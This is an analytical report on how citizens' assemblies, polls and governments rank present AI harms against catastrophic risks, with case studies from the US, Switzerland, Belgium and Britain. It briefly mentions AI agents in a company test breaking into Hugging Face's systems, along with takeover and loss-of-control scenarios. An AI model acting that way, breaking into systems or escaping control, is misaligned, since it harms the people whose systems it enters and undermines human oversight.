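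In 2005 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and two colleagues brought together small groups in Colorado, some from liberal Boulder and others from conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and members of each group came to think more alike. Each group had little political variety, and none had a moderator or balanced briefings.

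Organisers can weaken each cause of polarisation. Choosing people by lot makes it less likely that a group will all lean the same way. Balanced materials give residents arguments that their neighbours may not know. A facilitator can draw out a member who disagrees before she falls silent, and a private vote at the end lets her disagree without facing the group's disapproval. Deliberative Polls and the Carnegie Mellon workshops use most of these measures. In the workshops, facilitators ask for reasons and participants make the final ranking individually.

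Balance is hard to achieve. At Harvard, Kestin put prepared objections to Soares, but there was no critic on stage to reply to his answers. Even with good materials and facilitators, the homeland security groups ranked nuclear terrorism first, third and sixth. Each group had only about nine people, so a few forceful speakers or chance differences in membership could have caused that spread. If the sixty residents worked as a single body, nobody would see such differences. Dividing them into six groups of ten, each reporting separately before they all met, would show which conclusions depended on who was in each group.

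### How much carries over to AI

The Carnegie Mellon method depends on its summary sheets, and researchers could probably write good ones for present AI harms. They can count fraud losses and measure errors in benefits software, much as they count deaths from tornadoes. A sheet on loss of control over AI would look more like the one on nuclear terrorism, with a range of estimates so wide that readers could reasonably rank the risk near the top or near the bottom. The range might be even wider for AI, because physicists know from past explosions what nuclear bombs do, but nobody has seen a superhuman AI system. For such a risk, deliberation may help people understand why they disagree without bringing their rankings much closer together.

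The sheets also need to specify the period they cover. The 2012 sheets described the risk to the United States over one year, which is reasonable for hurricanes. For AI, one year would leave out even more of the possible danger from advanced systems than the five years in the Delphi study did. Whoever picked the period would largely determine the ranking before residents read the sheets.

Players in these games also knew exactly what each choice would cost and what later players would gain, whereas a government that spends $50 million on testing advanced models might prevent a catastrophe or achieve nothing. It is somewhat reassuring that voting still worked when the limit was ambiguous, but those players could at least be sure that taking less would help. Players could also harm only strangers who came later. With AI, most of the victims of a catastrophe in 2035 would be alive today, and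 some present harms, such as a lasting increase in inequality, could affect people not yet born. A member who spoke for future generations would therefore not always side with the ministry that tests advanced models.

Yahaba's residents could inspect a treatment plant, and their engineers knew roughly how long pipes last. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to let residents watch a model misbehave in a test. That might teach them something about today's systems, but it would be a poor guide to much more advanced ones.

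The procedures seem more likely to transfer than the results. Private rankings before and after discussion, comparable sheets and several separate groups would all help people to think about AI, whatever they concluded. Researchers could also use them to test how much a ranking depends on the forecasts. They could give half of the groups a sheet on loss of control from the more alarmed forecasters and the other half a sheet from the calmer ones, keeping everything else the same. If the risk came second in one half and ninth in the other, the government would know that the ranking mostly reflected the forecasters' opinions. If it came fourth in both, the residents' ranking would deserve more weight in dividing the $100 million.

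## What happened when citizens deliberated about AI

Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans voted online on what would make AI safe. The vote, held only weeks after the extinction statement, was one of the closest attempts outside the laboratory to rank present harms and catastrophic risks together. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that wants public input to shape new technologies, ran the vote and described it in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would meet some participants and respond to the results.

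### 136 statements, two at a time

The vote was a wiki survey, in which participants see two statements at a time and choose the one they prefer. They can also add their own statements for others to vote on. Each statement was supposed to complete a sentence about AI safety whose opening ended in "I want to make sure". The organisers wrote 92 statements to start the voting, and participants added another 44 that passed moderation. The organisers hoped the results would guide evaluations, or tests of how a model behaves, so their own statements covered which risks mattered, who might be affected, and who should measure and reduce the risks.

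The Collective Intelligence Project describes a statement's "Priority Score" as its ratio of wins to losses, but the published scores look more like percentages of contests won. The highest score in the survey was 67, and a statement that won 67 of 100 contests would have a win-loss ratio of only about 2. If the scores are percentages, a statement that won as often as it lost would score 50.

The score compares statements with one another and doesn't measure agreement. A voter who strongly wants both to prevent misinformation and to make sure that AI helps people may still have to choose between them. A statement that almost everybody agrees with can therefore have a low score, and its score would rise if the organisers added less popular statements.

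The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average score. The table shows the top nine.

| Rank | Category | What the statements concerned | Number of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | How far people can monitor and control AI | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | Whether people know how AI works | 5 |
| 3 | Governance | Regulation, openness and companies' accountability | 32 |
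| 4 | Misuse | Scams, hacking, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | Accuracy and reliability | 12 |
| 6 | Advanced AI | AI agents that take over or develop survival instincts | 10 |
| 7 | Ecosystem | Monopolies and arms races among developers | 6 |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | Unequal treatment of different groups | 14 |
| 9 | Social and economic | Jobs, inequality, democracy and the environment | 21 |

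The voters cared most about how to keep AI in check. Among the 11 of 15 categories that describe a type of risk, advanced AI came third, ahead of unequal treatment and job loss. These Americans evidently considered an AI takeover plausible enough to compete with familiar harms. The worry that regulation would be too heavy-handed came last overall.

The ranking of the categories is still a weak basis for a budget. The misuse category includes both biological weapons and scams, so it mixes catastrophic risks with present harms. Somebody who fears losing control of AI could vote for oversight without choosing any statement about takeover. The averages can also mislead. A category with two statements that score 65 and 35 ranks below one with two statements that both score 51, even though the first contains the voters' favourite. The statement counts in the full list of categories add up to 166,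 which is 30 more than the voters saw, so the organisers apparently counted some statements more than once.

One of the least popular statements was that AI models are dangerous and governments should regulate them like nuclear weapons. It scored 35, third from the bottom. Voters could have rejected it because they thought the danger was exaggerated, or because they accepted the danger but thought the policy was too strict. The wording was also flawed, because when combined with the opening words, the statement literally means that the voter wants to make sure AI models are dangerous.

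A statement about people becoming too attached to chatbots as partners or friends scored almost as low, at 37. American states have since passed laws on companion chatbots. If voters' concerns have shifted as much as legislators' have, the 2023 ranking is a poor guide to what the same people would want now.

All five of the highest-scoring statements came from participants, although the organisers had written two-thirds of the statements that people voted on. If authorship had made no difference, this would happen only about three times in a thousand. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), written by the group behind the voting software, argues that the public expanded the experts' agenda rather than simply confirming it. This is probably true, although luck may have helped. Participants' statements joined the vote later, so they probably took part in fewer contests, which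 makes extreme scores more likely.

### How much of this was deliberation

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, summarises what theorists usually require of deliberation. Participants need relevant information and a roughly equal chance to speak and be heard. They should aim at the common good, and other people should be able to trace the outcome back to the discussion.

By this standard, the 1,000 voters hardly deliberated. They could read one another's statements, but the published method includes no briefing, opposing experts or discussion, so their ranking is closer to an ordinary poll than to a jury's verdict.

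The organisers contacted the first few participants who had asked to do more, talked to each for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious, and invited six to a roundtable with OpenAI. One, who used ChatGPT every day, compared it to satellite navigation, which she thought had left people unable to remember their own way around. She saw herself becoming dependent on AI in the same way. Another feared that governments would rely on AI until people lost control over their lives, even if the AI made better decisions than they did. That fear is hard to classify as a present harm or a catastrophic risk, because people would lose control of their society through a process that starts with ordinary products.

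A third participant had assumed that he could teach chatbots, but he found out at the roundtable that they don't generally learn from what their users tell them. Voting between pairs of statements in the survey could not have revealed his mistake or corrected it, as this short conversation did.

The organisers recommended that companies monitor their models after release, test for overreliance, show that they enforce their rules against misuse, share data on how people use the models, explain the technology better and give the public more chances to contribute. None of these recommendations is specifically about an AI takeover, although an appendix suggests tests for models that seek power. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's safety policy of the time because it covered threats to national security after a model's release but not scams, disinformation or hate speech. Their advice therefore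 focused more on present harms than the ranking did.

OpenAI replied in two paragraphs. The company agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and said it had already discussed the problem in a technical document about GPT-4. It had also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. It said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but it named no new test, deadline or budget and did not comment on where advanced AI had ranked. OpenAI had promised only to consider the results and respond, which it did, but the reply did not show whether the vote had changed any decision.

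### Four days in French-speaking Switzerland

A citizens' assembly in November 2025 gave its members far more time. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the federal statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and that 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to attend all four days.

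The organisers chose 40 of the volunteers in a lottery weighted to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and political views. For example, 49% of the volunteers had a university-level education, but 38% of the members did. They did not weight the lottery for views about AI. Only about one in 40 of the people who received a letter had volunteered, so the members may have been unusually interested in the subject.

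The questionnaire asked about loss of control directly. The table shows how many people were very or extremely concerned about each problem.

| Problem | Very or extremely concerned |
|---|---|
| Hacking and other malicious uses | 81% |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% |
| Loss of privacy | 65% |
| AI that becomes too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% |
| Job losses | 59% |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% |

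Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of the answers, but a larger share of respondents chose it, because most people gave two answers. Data protection received 36.4% of the answers and was chosen by 68% of respondents. The same ratio implies that about 40% of respondents chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, compared with about 17% for preventing unemployment and supporting workers. Respondents may have understood "dangerous AI" as anything from a faulty car to a superhuman system, but the 734 respondents clearly did not ignore the possibility of losing control.

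On the first day, the members heard from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center. He covered the history of AI, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, and Swiss AI projects. Two members of parliament then discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. On the second day, Salathé and Olga Baranova, from the Swiss organisation CH++, spoke about the changes AI was bringing. The members then worked in groups to identify important issues and held a preference vote, which left eight clusters of issues by the end of the first weekend.

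Two weeks later, the members reduced the eight issues to five by merging some and deciding that another should not be a separate issue. The five groups then drafted objectives and proposals, and the whole assembly discussed the proposals and voted where it had to choose between them. The EPFL AI Center does not give the vote totals or name the issue that the members set aside.

The assembly made 20 proposals, by the organisers' count. The members wanted a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, stronger copyright, an independent body to audit ethical standards, and a task force against cybercrime. They also wanted more money for sports clubs, theatre and other activities that bring people together in person. Job loss became one of the five issues, although few survey respondents had made it a priority. The members proposed a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

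No proposal specifically concerned a catastrophe. The preamble comes closest, describing AI as a "good servant, bad master" and calling for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. But the members did not turn this principle into a proposal, for example by asking the new federal office to test advanced models.

Deliberation may have changed the members' priorities. They may have concluded that job loss was nearer and easier for Switzerland to address. But the briefing may also have influenced them, since its listed topics did not include catastrophic risk, although somebody may have raised it in questions. The members also proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL, the organiser, as an example recipient. That may be good policy, but it would be more convincing as an independent judgement if the main expert had not also come from EPFL.

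In a final questionnaire, 39 members gave the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI than before. There was apparently no comparison group, so news or the pleasure of taking part could explain some of that change. The neutrality score is good evidence that the speakers didn't seem to push an opinion, but weaker evidence that they covered every important subject, because listeners notice a slanted argument more easily than a missing one.

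### Two deliberations from Stanford

The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University runs some of its Deliberative Polls online. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the format of an earlier poll on chatbots, run for Meta. Participants read arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in small moderated groups and question experts.

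*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes how the lab used this method in October 2025 to examine a Colorado law on automated decisions. Researchers compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67 people, respectively, who did not deliberate. This design is better than the Swiss one for measuring changes of mind. If a scandal about biased software had broken that week, the control groups would have heard about it too, so the researchers would not have mistaken its effect for the effect of discussion.

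The sample sizes limit what such a comparison can show. If half the people in each group support a proposal, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about nine percentage points between the national participants and their control group in 19 out of 20 cases. For Colorado, the margin is about 18 points. Asking the same people before and after can reveal smaller changes, but a modest shift among 52 Coloradans would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

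The law concerned systems that make predictions about people and help decide how to treat them. Participants discussed the use of these systems in workplaces, healthcare and housing, along with consumers' rights and the legal duties of developers and the businesses that use their software. In the $100 million example, the ministry with the auditors would handle similar matters. Generative AI was outside the scope, so a participant who was more worried about a chatbot that could help build a biological weapon had no proposal to support. Even a large change of opinion in this poll could show only how people wanted to regulate automated decisions, so a government could not use it to rank the risks of those decisions against catastrophic risks.

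A month later, the lab held a forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, 503 people from the United States and India took part online. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials for accuracy and balance. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to those uses if the agents protected privacy and asked for approval before completing an action.

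Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the forum's guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. These are sensible questions for companies designing products, but they treat an agent as something that works for a customer, and "high-risk" meant tasks such as moving that customer's money. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems eight months later were part of a company's internal test, so the forum's favourite safeguard, having the customer approve the agent's next step, would not have applied to them.

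### Panels in Britain and Belgium

In November 2023, the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, where governments and companies discussed the most advanced models. The People's Panel on AI met in London the same week. On November 2, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), the members attended talks on AI and work, watched recordings of the Summit's closing session, and heard from a panel of experts. They then considered how industry, universities, government and civil society should respond to AI.

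Most of the talks the panel heard came from the AI Fringe, a separate series of events organised to widen the discussion beyond the Summit's focus on the most advanced systems. The panel therefore learned about those systems partly from recordings of officials, while speakers on other subjects appeared in person. This might have made the familiar harms easier to discuss. Unlike participants in the narrower Stanford poll, members heard something of both debates.

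Belgium held a larger panel in 2024, during its rotating presidency of the European Union. Its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organised the panel and chose AI as the subject. The organisers sent 16,000 invitations and drew 60 members at random (see Agence Europe, 2024, on the first meeting). The members met over three weekends between February and April, according to AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event*.

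The panel wrote nine key messages. Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) lists first the message that AI should help people at work, not replace them. *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, from Belgium's FPS Foreign Affairs, emphasises the general call for responsible AI that serves everyone. Press Club Brussels noted a gap between the members' concerns and the EU's new AI law, which in its view did not sufficiently address the environment or deepfakes.

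Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the members produced a vision of what they did and did not want from AI instead of a list of recommendations. They were not trying to write a complete programme. A government could use the vision to check whether its policies were missing something, as the comparison with the AI law did. It could not use the order of the nine messages to divide a budget, since a message can come first only because it makes a good opening.

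### Six cases compared

The table gives the time in days or describes the format, because days are a poor measure of how long people talked to one another.

| Case | Who commissioned it | Question | Was catastrophe on the agenda? | Time and format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wiki survey, June 2023 | The Collective Intelligence Project, with OpenAI as audience | What would make AI safe for the public? | Yes, in statements about advanced AI and some about misuse | Two weeks of online voting, then a roundtable for six | Oversight first, advanced AI sixth of 15 |
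| UK People's Panel, November 2023 | Connected by Data | How should society respond to AI? | Partly, through recordings of the Summit | Talks and group sessions during the week of the Summit | A chapter in the AI Fringe's report |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry | What should the future of AI in the EU look like? | The theme was broad enough for members to raise it | Three weekends | Nine key messages |
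| US Deliberative Poll, October 2025 | Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab | How should the law treat automated decisions? | No | Small groups and questions to experts | Opinions compared with control groups |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | EPFL AI Center | Which AI issues matter most, and what should be done? | In the earlier survey, but not among the listed briefing topics | Four days | 20 proposals, none specifically on catastrophe |
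| US and Indian forum, November 2025 | Stanford and six companies | How should people use AI agents? | Not in the guiding questions | Small groups online and questions to experts | Support for low-risk uses, and for others with safeguards |

None of these six groups had to divide money, staff or effort between present harms and catastrophic risks. The wiki survey came closest, because a voter could see a statement about AI takeover next to one about jobs and had to choose between them, but its voters had the least discussion. The Swiss and Belgian members had several days to talk, but their organisers did not ask them to make that choice. All six groups met before July 2026, so none could consider the Hugging Face break-in.

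### Who decided what people could choose

Agenda control is much easier to see in these cases than in the tornado and water pipe experiments, where everyone roughly agreed on the options.

The organisers of the wiki survey removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and irrelevant comments. They also removed statements they could not act on, such as one participant's view that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". They were looking for things a company could test or change, and a company that builds AI is unlikely to give it up because of a survey. But this participant had answered the question. If she thought that AI might kill everyone, not building it was the most direct way to make the public safe.

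At the other extreme, somebody had suggested getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild". That statement stayed in the vote, even though OpenAI could not abolish regulations either. It came last, with a score of 20, and the organisers took this as evidence that people categorically reject a "Wild West" approach to AI. The score is good evidence that deregulation was unpopular compared with the other options, but it does not show how many people would have preferred to stop AI altogether, because they never had the chance to vote for that. Because only one extreme was removed, the published results make the public look more content with regulated development than it may have been.

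A narrow scope can have the same effect as deleting an answer. The wiki survey asked voters about AI in general, but the organisers wrote their statements mainly for large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The Colorado poll covered automated decisions and left out generative AI, and the company forum covered agents. Each scope is reasonable by itself, but none of the three had participants properly weigh a program that scores loan applicants against a model that might help make a pathogen. A government that read all three reports would learn about each technology but get little help in deciding how to split the $100 million.

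Whoever commissions a deliberation often chooses its scope. In *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, Malkin and Alnemr examine the purpose and design of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A company naturally asks about decisions it is prepared to make, such as whether an AI agent should request approval before buying something. It has much less reason to ask whether governments should spend more on restraining companies. Academics can check the briefing materials for balance, as they did at the Stanford forum, but that doesn't broaden the questions participants are asked.

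Public bodies control agendas too. The Belgian ministry chose the theme of its panel, and a professor from the university centre that organised the Swiss assembly gave its main presentation. Agenda control does not always exclude catastrophic risks. The British Summit concentrated on the most advanced models, and the AI Fringe was meant to correct that. If the 60 residents heard only from the Summit's speakers, they might put testing advanced models first, and if they heard only talks on AI and work, they might put job loss first. Nobody could tell in either case how much of the ranking reflected the residents' own views.

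### What a silent report can mean

The 40 Swiss participants spent four days on AI and did not ask for any protection against catastrophe in their proposals. They may have considered the danger and dismissed it, but several other explanations fit the report equally well.

The members may never have discussed it. People tend to work with the information they have just received, so a resident who has spent the morning learning about data protection is more likely to propose something about data protection.

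Members of the Swiss assembly may also have thought that preventing a loss of control over AI was somebody else's job. They addressed their proposals to Swiss society and politicians, and no leading AI company is Swiss. A member could believe that losing control of AI was the gravest danger and still propose retraining for workers, because a Swiss canton can pay for retraining but cannot inspect a model in California. That choice would reflect a judgement about what Switzerland can do, and US citizens with the same fears might propose something different.

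A procedure designed to find common ground can also exclude a concern that many people share. If each of the 40 members could vote for five of the eight issues, they would cast 200 votes, an average of 25 per issue. If their views matched those of the survey respondents, about 16 members would consider uncontrolled AI one of the two most important priorities. If the other 24 left it out of their five, it would receive 16 votes and very probably be excluded, even though two in five members considered it a top priority. This is only an illustration, since the real assembly chose its five issues through discussion, but discussion that aims at agreement can have the same result.

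Finally, some participants may have supported general proposals because they feared an AI takeover. Such a fear might lead someone to support an independent audit body, a federal AI office or limits on autonomous decisions, but so might a fear of biased software. The report records the proposals and not the reasons people supported them. The American voters' preference for oversight could also reflect either fear.

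These explanations don't show that citizens privately rank catastrophe high. The Swiss members could choose any issues, and those who cared most about losing control of AI could have argued for including it. Their silence is therefore some evidence about their priorities. It is much better evidence than the silence of the Colorado participants, who were discussing a law on a different subject, but weaker than a recorded vote. If the organisers had listed loss of control as an option, briefed the members on it and published the votes for every issue, readers could see how many votes it lost by.

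## Who sets the priorities now

None of those six groups divided a budget, but ministers, companies, donors and legislators divide money and attention among AI risks every year without the groups' help. The case for public deliberation depends on how well these decision-makers set priorities, since the sixty residents would seldom be replacing a parliament that has read all the evidence. In November 2026 the UN's human rights chief called present practice almost medieval, with power in the hands of a few technology barons, according to Digital Journal's *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (2026). Companies hold a great deal of power, but elected politicians made many of the decisions described below.

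### Four summits, four themes

Since 2023, governments have met at a series of AI summits, and each host has largely chosen what the others would discuss.

| Summit | Official name | Main themes |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Misuse of the most advanced models, and loss of control over them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
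| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | "People, Planet and Progress", with safe and trusted AI as one of seven working themes |

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Fifteen months later in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. Britain said this was because the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

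The hosts' interests explain this sequence better than the evidence about AI does, because models became steadily more capable throughout. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits. The later summits gave more attention to work and inequality, which Bletchley had largely left to the fringe events. But the agenda changed because the host changed, and nobody had to show that catastrophic risks had become less urgent.

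### An institute, a law and a company policy

Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. Its stated aim was to protect citizens from people who would use AI against them. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, describes a shift from safety to narrower security concerns, meant to encourage innovation.

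The institute's new remit dropped bias but kept fraud and images of child abuse, so it doesn't simply favour catastrophic risks over present harms. This gave victims of online fraud an advocate inside government and took one away from defendants with wrongly inflated risk scores. Ministers could make the change without a vote in Parliament because the institute had no basis in statute.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both present and long-term risks. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" software, including programs that score loan applicants or screen job candidates. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice for these developers lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

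A law can cover both kinds of risk without ranking them, but someone still has to decide which duties start first. The EU's duties for the most capable models began to apply in August 2025. Its duties for high-risk software were due a year later, but the EU postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest, after the European Commission said that the necessary technical standards were not ready. The reason was administrative, not a judgement that catastrophe matters more, but the delay means that people affected by such software, such as loan applicants, will wait longer for protection.

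Companies can change course with less explanation. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped this promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The argument has some force, since in the experiment where a vote restrained three of five players, the other two usually emptied the pool anyway. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic decided by itself how to weigh the danger against its competitive position.

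Private donors also decide for themselves which kind of risk to spend money on reducing. But the money is their own, so the argument for giving the public a say is weaker in their case than for a ministry.

### Closed forums and an election

Legislators have to answer to voters, but they sometimes meet in private. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums" and excluded the public and the press. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object that technology executives had extraordinary access to senators and that the Senate released no comprehensive record. They also say that the resulting report emphasised new funding for AI and contained little about safeguards.

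Hickok and Rotenberg had opposed the format from the start, so they are not neutral judges. The forums were also broader than their account might suggest, with sessions on work, elections and privacy as well as one on "doomsday scenarios". But outsiders can't tell how senators weighed the doomsday scenarios against the other topics, because there is no record, whereas even a bad citizens' assembly normally publishes its briefing papers.

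Elections can make AI a higher political priority without settling which risk should come first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from that month's midterms in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. A voter angry about a data centre's electricity use and one who feared extinction would have given the same answer. The Democrats won both houses and now have to decide what those voters meant. Some of their incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it might take work away from their own committees. If they succeed, rivalry over committee powers may shape priorities more than any comparison of the risks.

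### Where public consent is a condition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Mike Mullen, formerly America's most senior military officer, according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*.

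The second condition gives the public something like a veto, but the statement does not say how anyone would measure buy-in. Polls would be a poor test because their results depend heavily on how the question is worded. A referendum would give a clear answer in one country, but people in every country are at risk. A mini-public could study the matter properly but could not consent for everyone else.

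The Marketing AI Institute reports that Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asks how anyone could prove superintelligence was safe without building it first. If no one could, a ban would need some approved institution to build it. Ball is objecting to the scientific condition, but the problem also affects the public condition, because people can't give informed consent to a system whose dangers nobody can describe.

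Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would instead make a ban depend on officials. It would ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a way to review models. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban might begin well before the point most people have in mind, depending largely on how the regulator interprets "broad".

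Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights published the second document, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), on September 14, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The report concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, all of which existing AI systems threaten. But the AI Bill it recommends would also deal with very powerful future systems.

Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, quotes the Bill's terms, which would prohibit developing or providing "very powerful AI systems", such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, "which risk causing widespread and very serious harm". That harm includes a system's ability to escape effective human control. The ban would cover only systems that carry this risk, so a developer could argue that its superintelligent system did not, and somebody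 would have to judge whether the developer was right. The same clause would ban subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions, so the committee grouped a present harm with a possible catastrophe.

The precise list of banned practices would follow a public consultation. This gives the public a smaller part than the superintelligence statement does, because the committee has already recommended bans and named the main candidates. A consultation also differs from deliberation, because a British ministry usually just publishes questions and accepts written answers from anyone. Companies and campaign groups employ people to write these answers, whereas a claimant whose benefits have stopped probably doesn't know the consultation exists. To find out what ordinary people would ban after hearing both sides, ministers would have to add a mini-public.

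The committee heard from academics, campaigners, lawyers, technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI. It lists no panel of ordinary citizens among its witnesses.

### The British government's answer

The government had two months to reply. A spokesperson first said that AI brought both opportunities and risks and that Britain had the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. The November 14 deadline then passed, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the government had made no commitments. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), Privacy International and other groups complained to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that they feared the silence showed how the government overlooked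 human rights in its approach to AI.

Ministers had been slow on catastrophic risks as well. In July 2024 the government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. By January 2026 it had produced neither a consultation nor a draft, as a speaker complained in a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, claimed in the autumn that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to train one. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

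A lawyer whom Breese quotes thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright holders may sue a developer who trains a model on unlicensed books, but that is different from a ban on training. The argument also leaves out the main danger. If someone in California loses control of an AI system, it could harm people in Leeds regardless of British copyright law. The government seems to recognise this too, since in October it proposed a clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

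Another parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reported on November 18. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. The committee says the government must decide which risks society should accept, on the advice of researchers, and answer to Parliament for the decision. This is Himmelreich's position in practice, and it is reasonable because voters can remove a government. But ministers have not made those decisions. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* notes that, in the meantime, companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Parliament has never set any thresholds, so an assembly that proposed them for ministers to accept or reject would take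 nothing away from it.

Priorities changed within days. A cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits, and the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham about growing risks. On November 30 he told a committee of MPs that AI was near a "tipping point". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham would then chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the *Financial Times*' judgement that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July.

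Downing Street says the views of the institute and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind informed Burnham. The institute's letter was more cautious than his speech. In it, the institute said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The cause of the attack was still under investigation, although the government was treating it as AI-enabled.

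Supporters of the distraction hypothesis could point out that the government gave loss of control a Cabinet committee in the same month that it failed to reply about discrimination. But Narayan had dismissed the case for a bill at the Labour Party conference, well before the institute's letter, so the letter can't have caused the delay. The attack was a present harm, and it drew attention to catastrophic risk, much as the Hugging Face break-in did in the American focus groups.

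The recent British Budget was also a real version of the 100-million-dollar question. It allocated £500 million to testing advanced models, defending against cyberattacks with AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street's announcement doesn't divide the sum among the three purposes or mention correcting faulty benefits software.

### Proposals for a standing assembly

Several groups want citizens to have a regular part in such decisions. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies proposes connecting deliberations around the world to the bodies where governments discuss AI. These bodies would create "docking points", set times and places at which they would have to consider the deliberations' findings. Davies had in mind the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting was due in July 2026, and the AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027.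 In the proposal, Davies and his colleagues are still asking leaders to create the docking points. They also ask donors to pay for community assemblies and for the staff who would link them to the international meetings.

The plan has the advantage of not depending on one host. If a dozen countries had held assemblies before the Paris summit, France could still have chosen its own theme, but would have had to explain why the theme differed from what the assemblies wanted.

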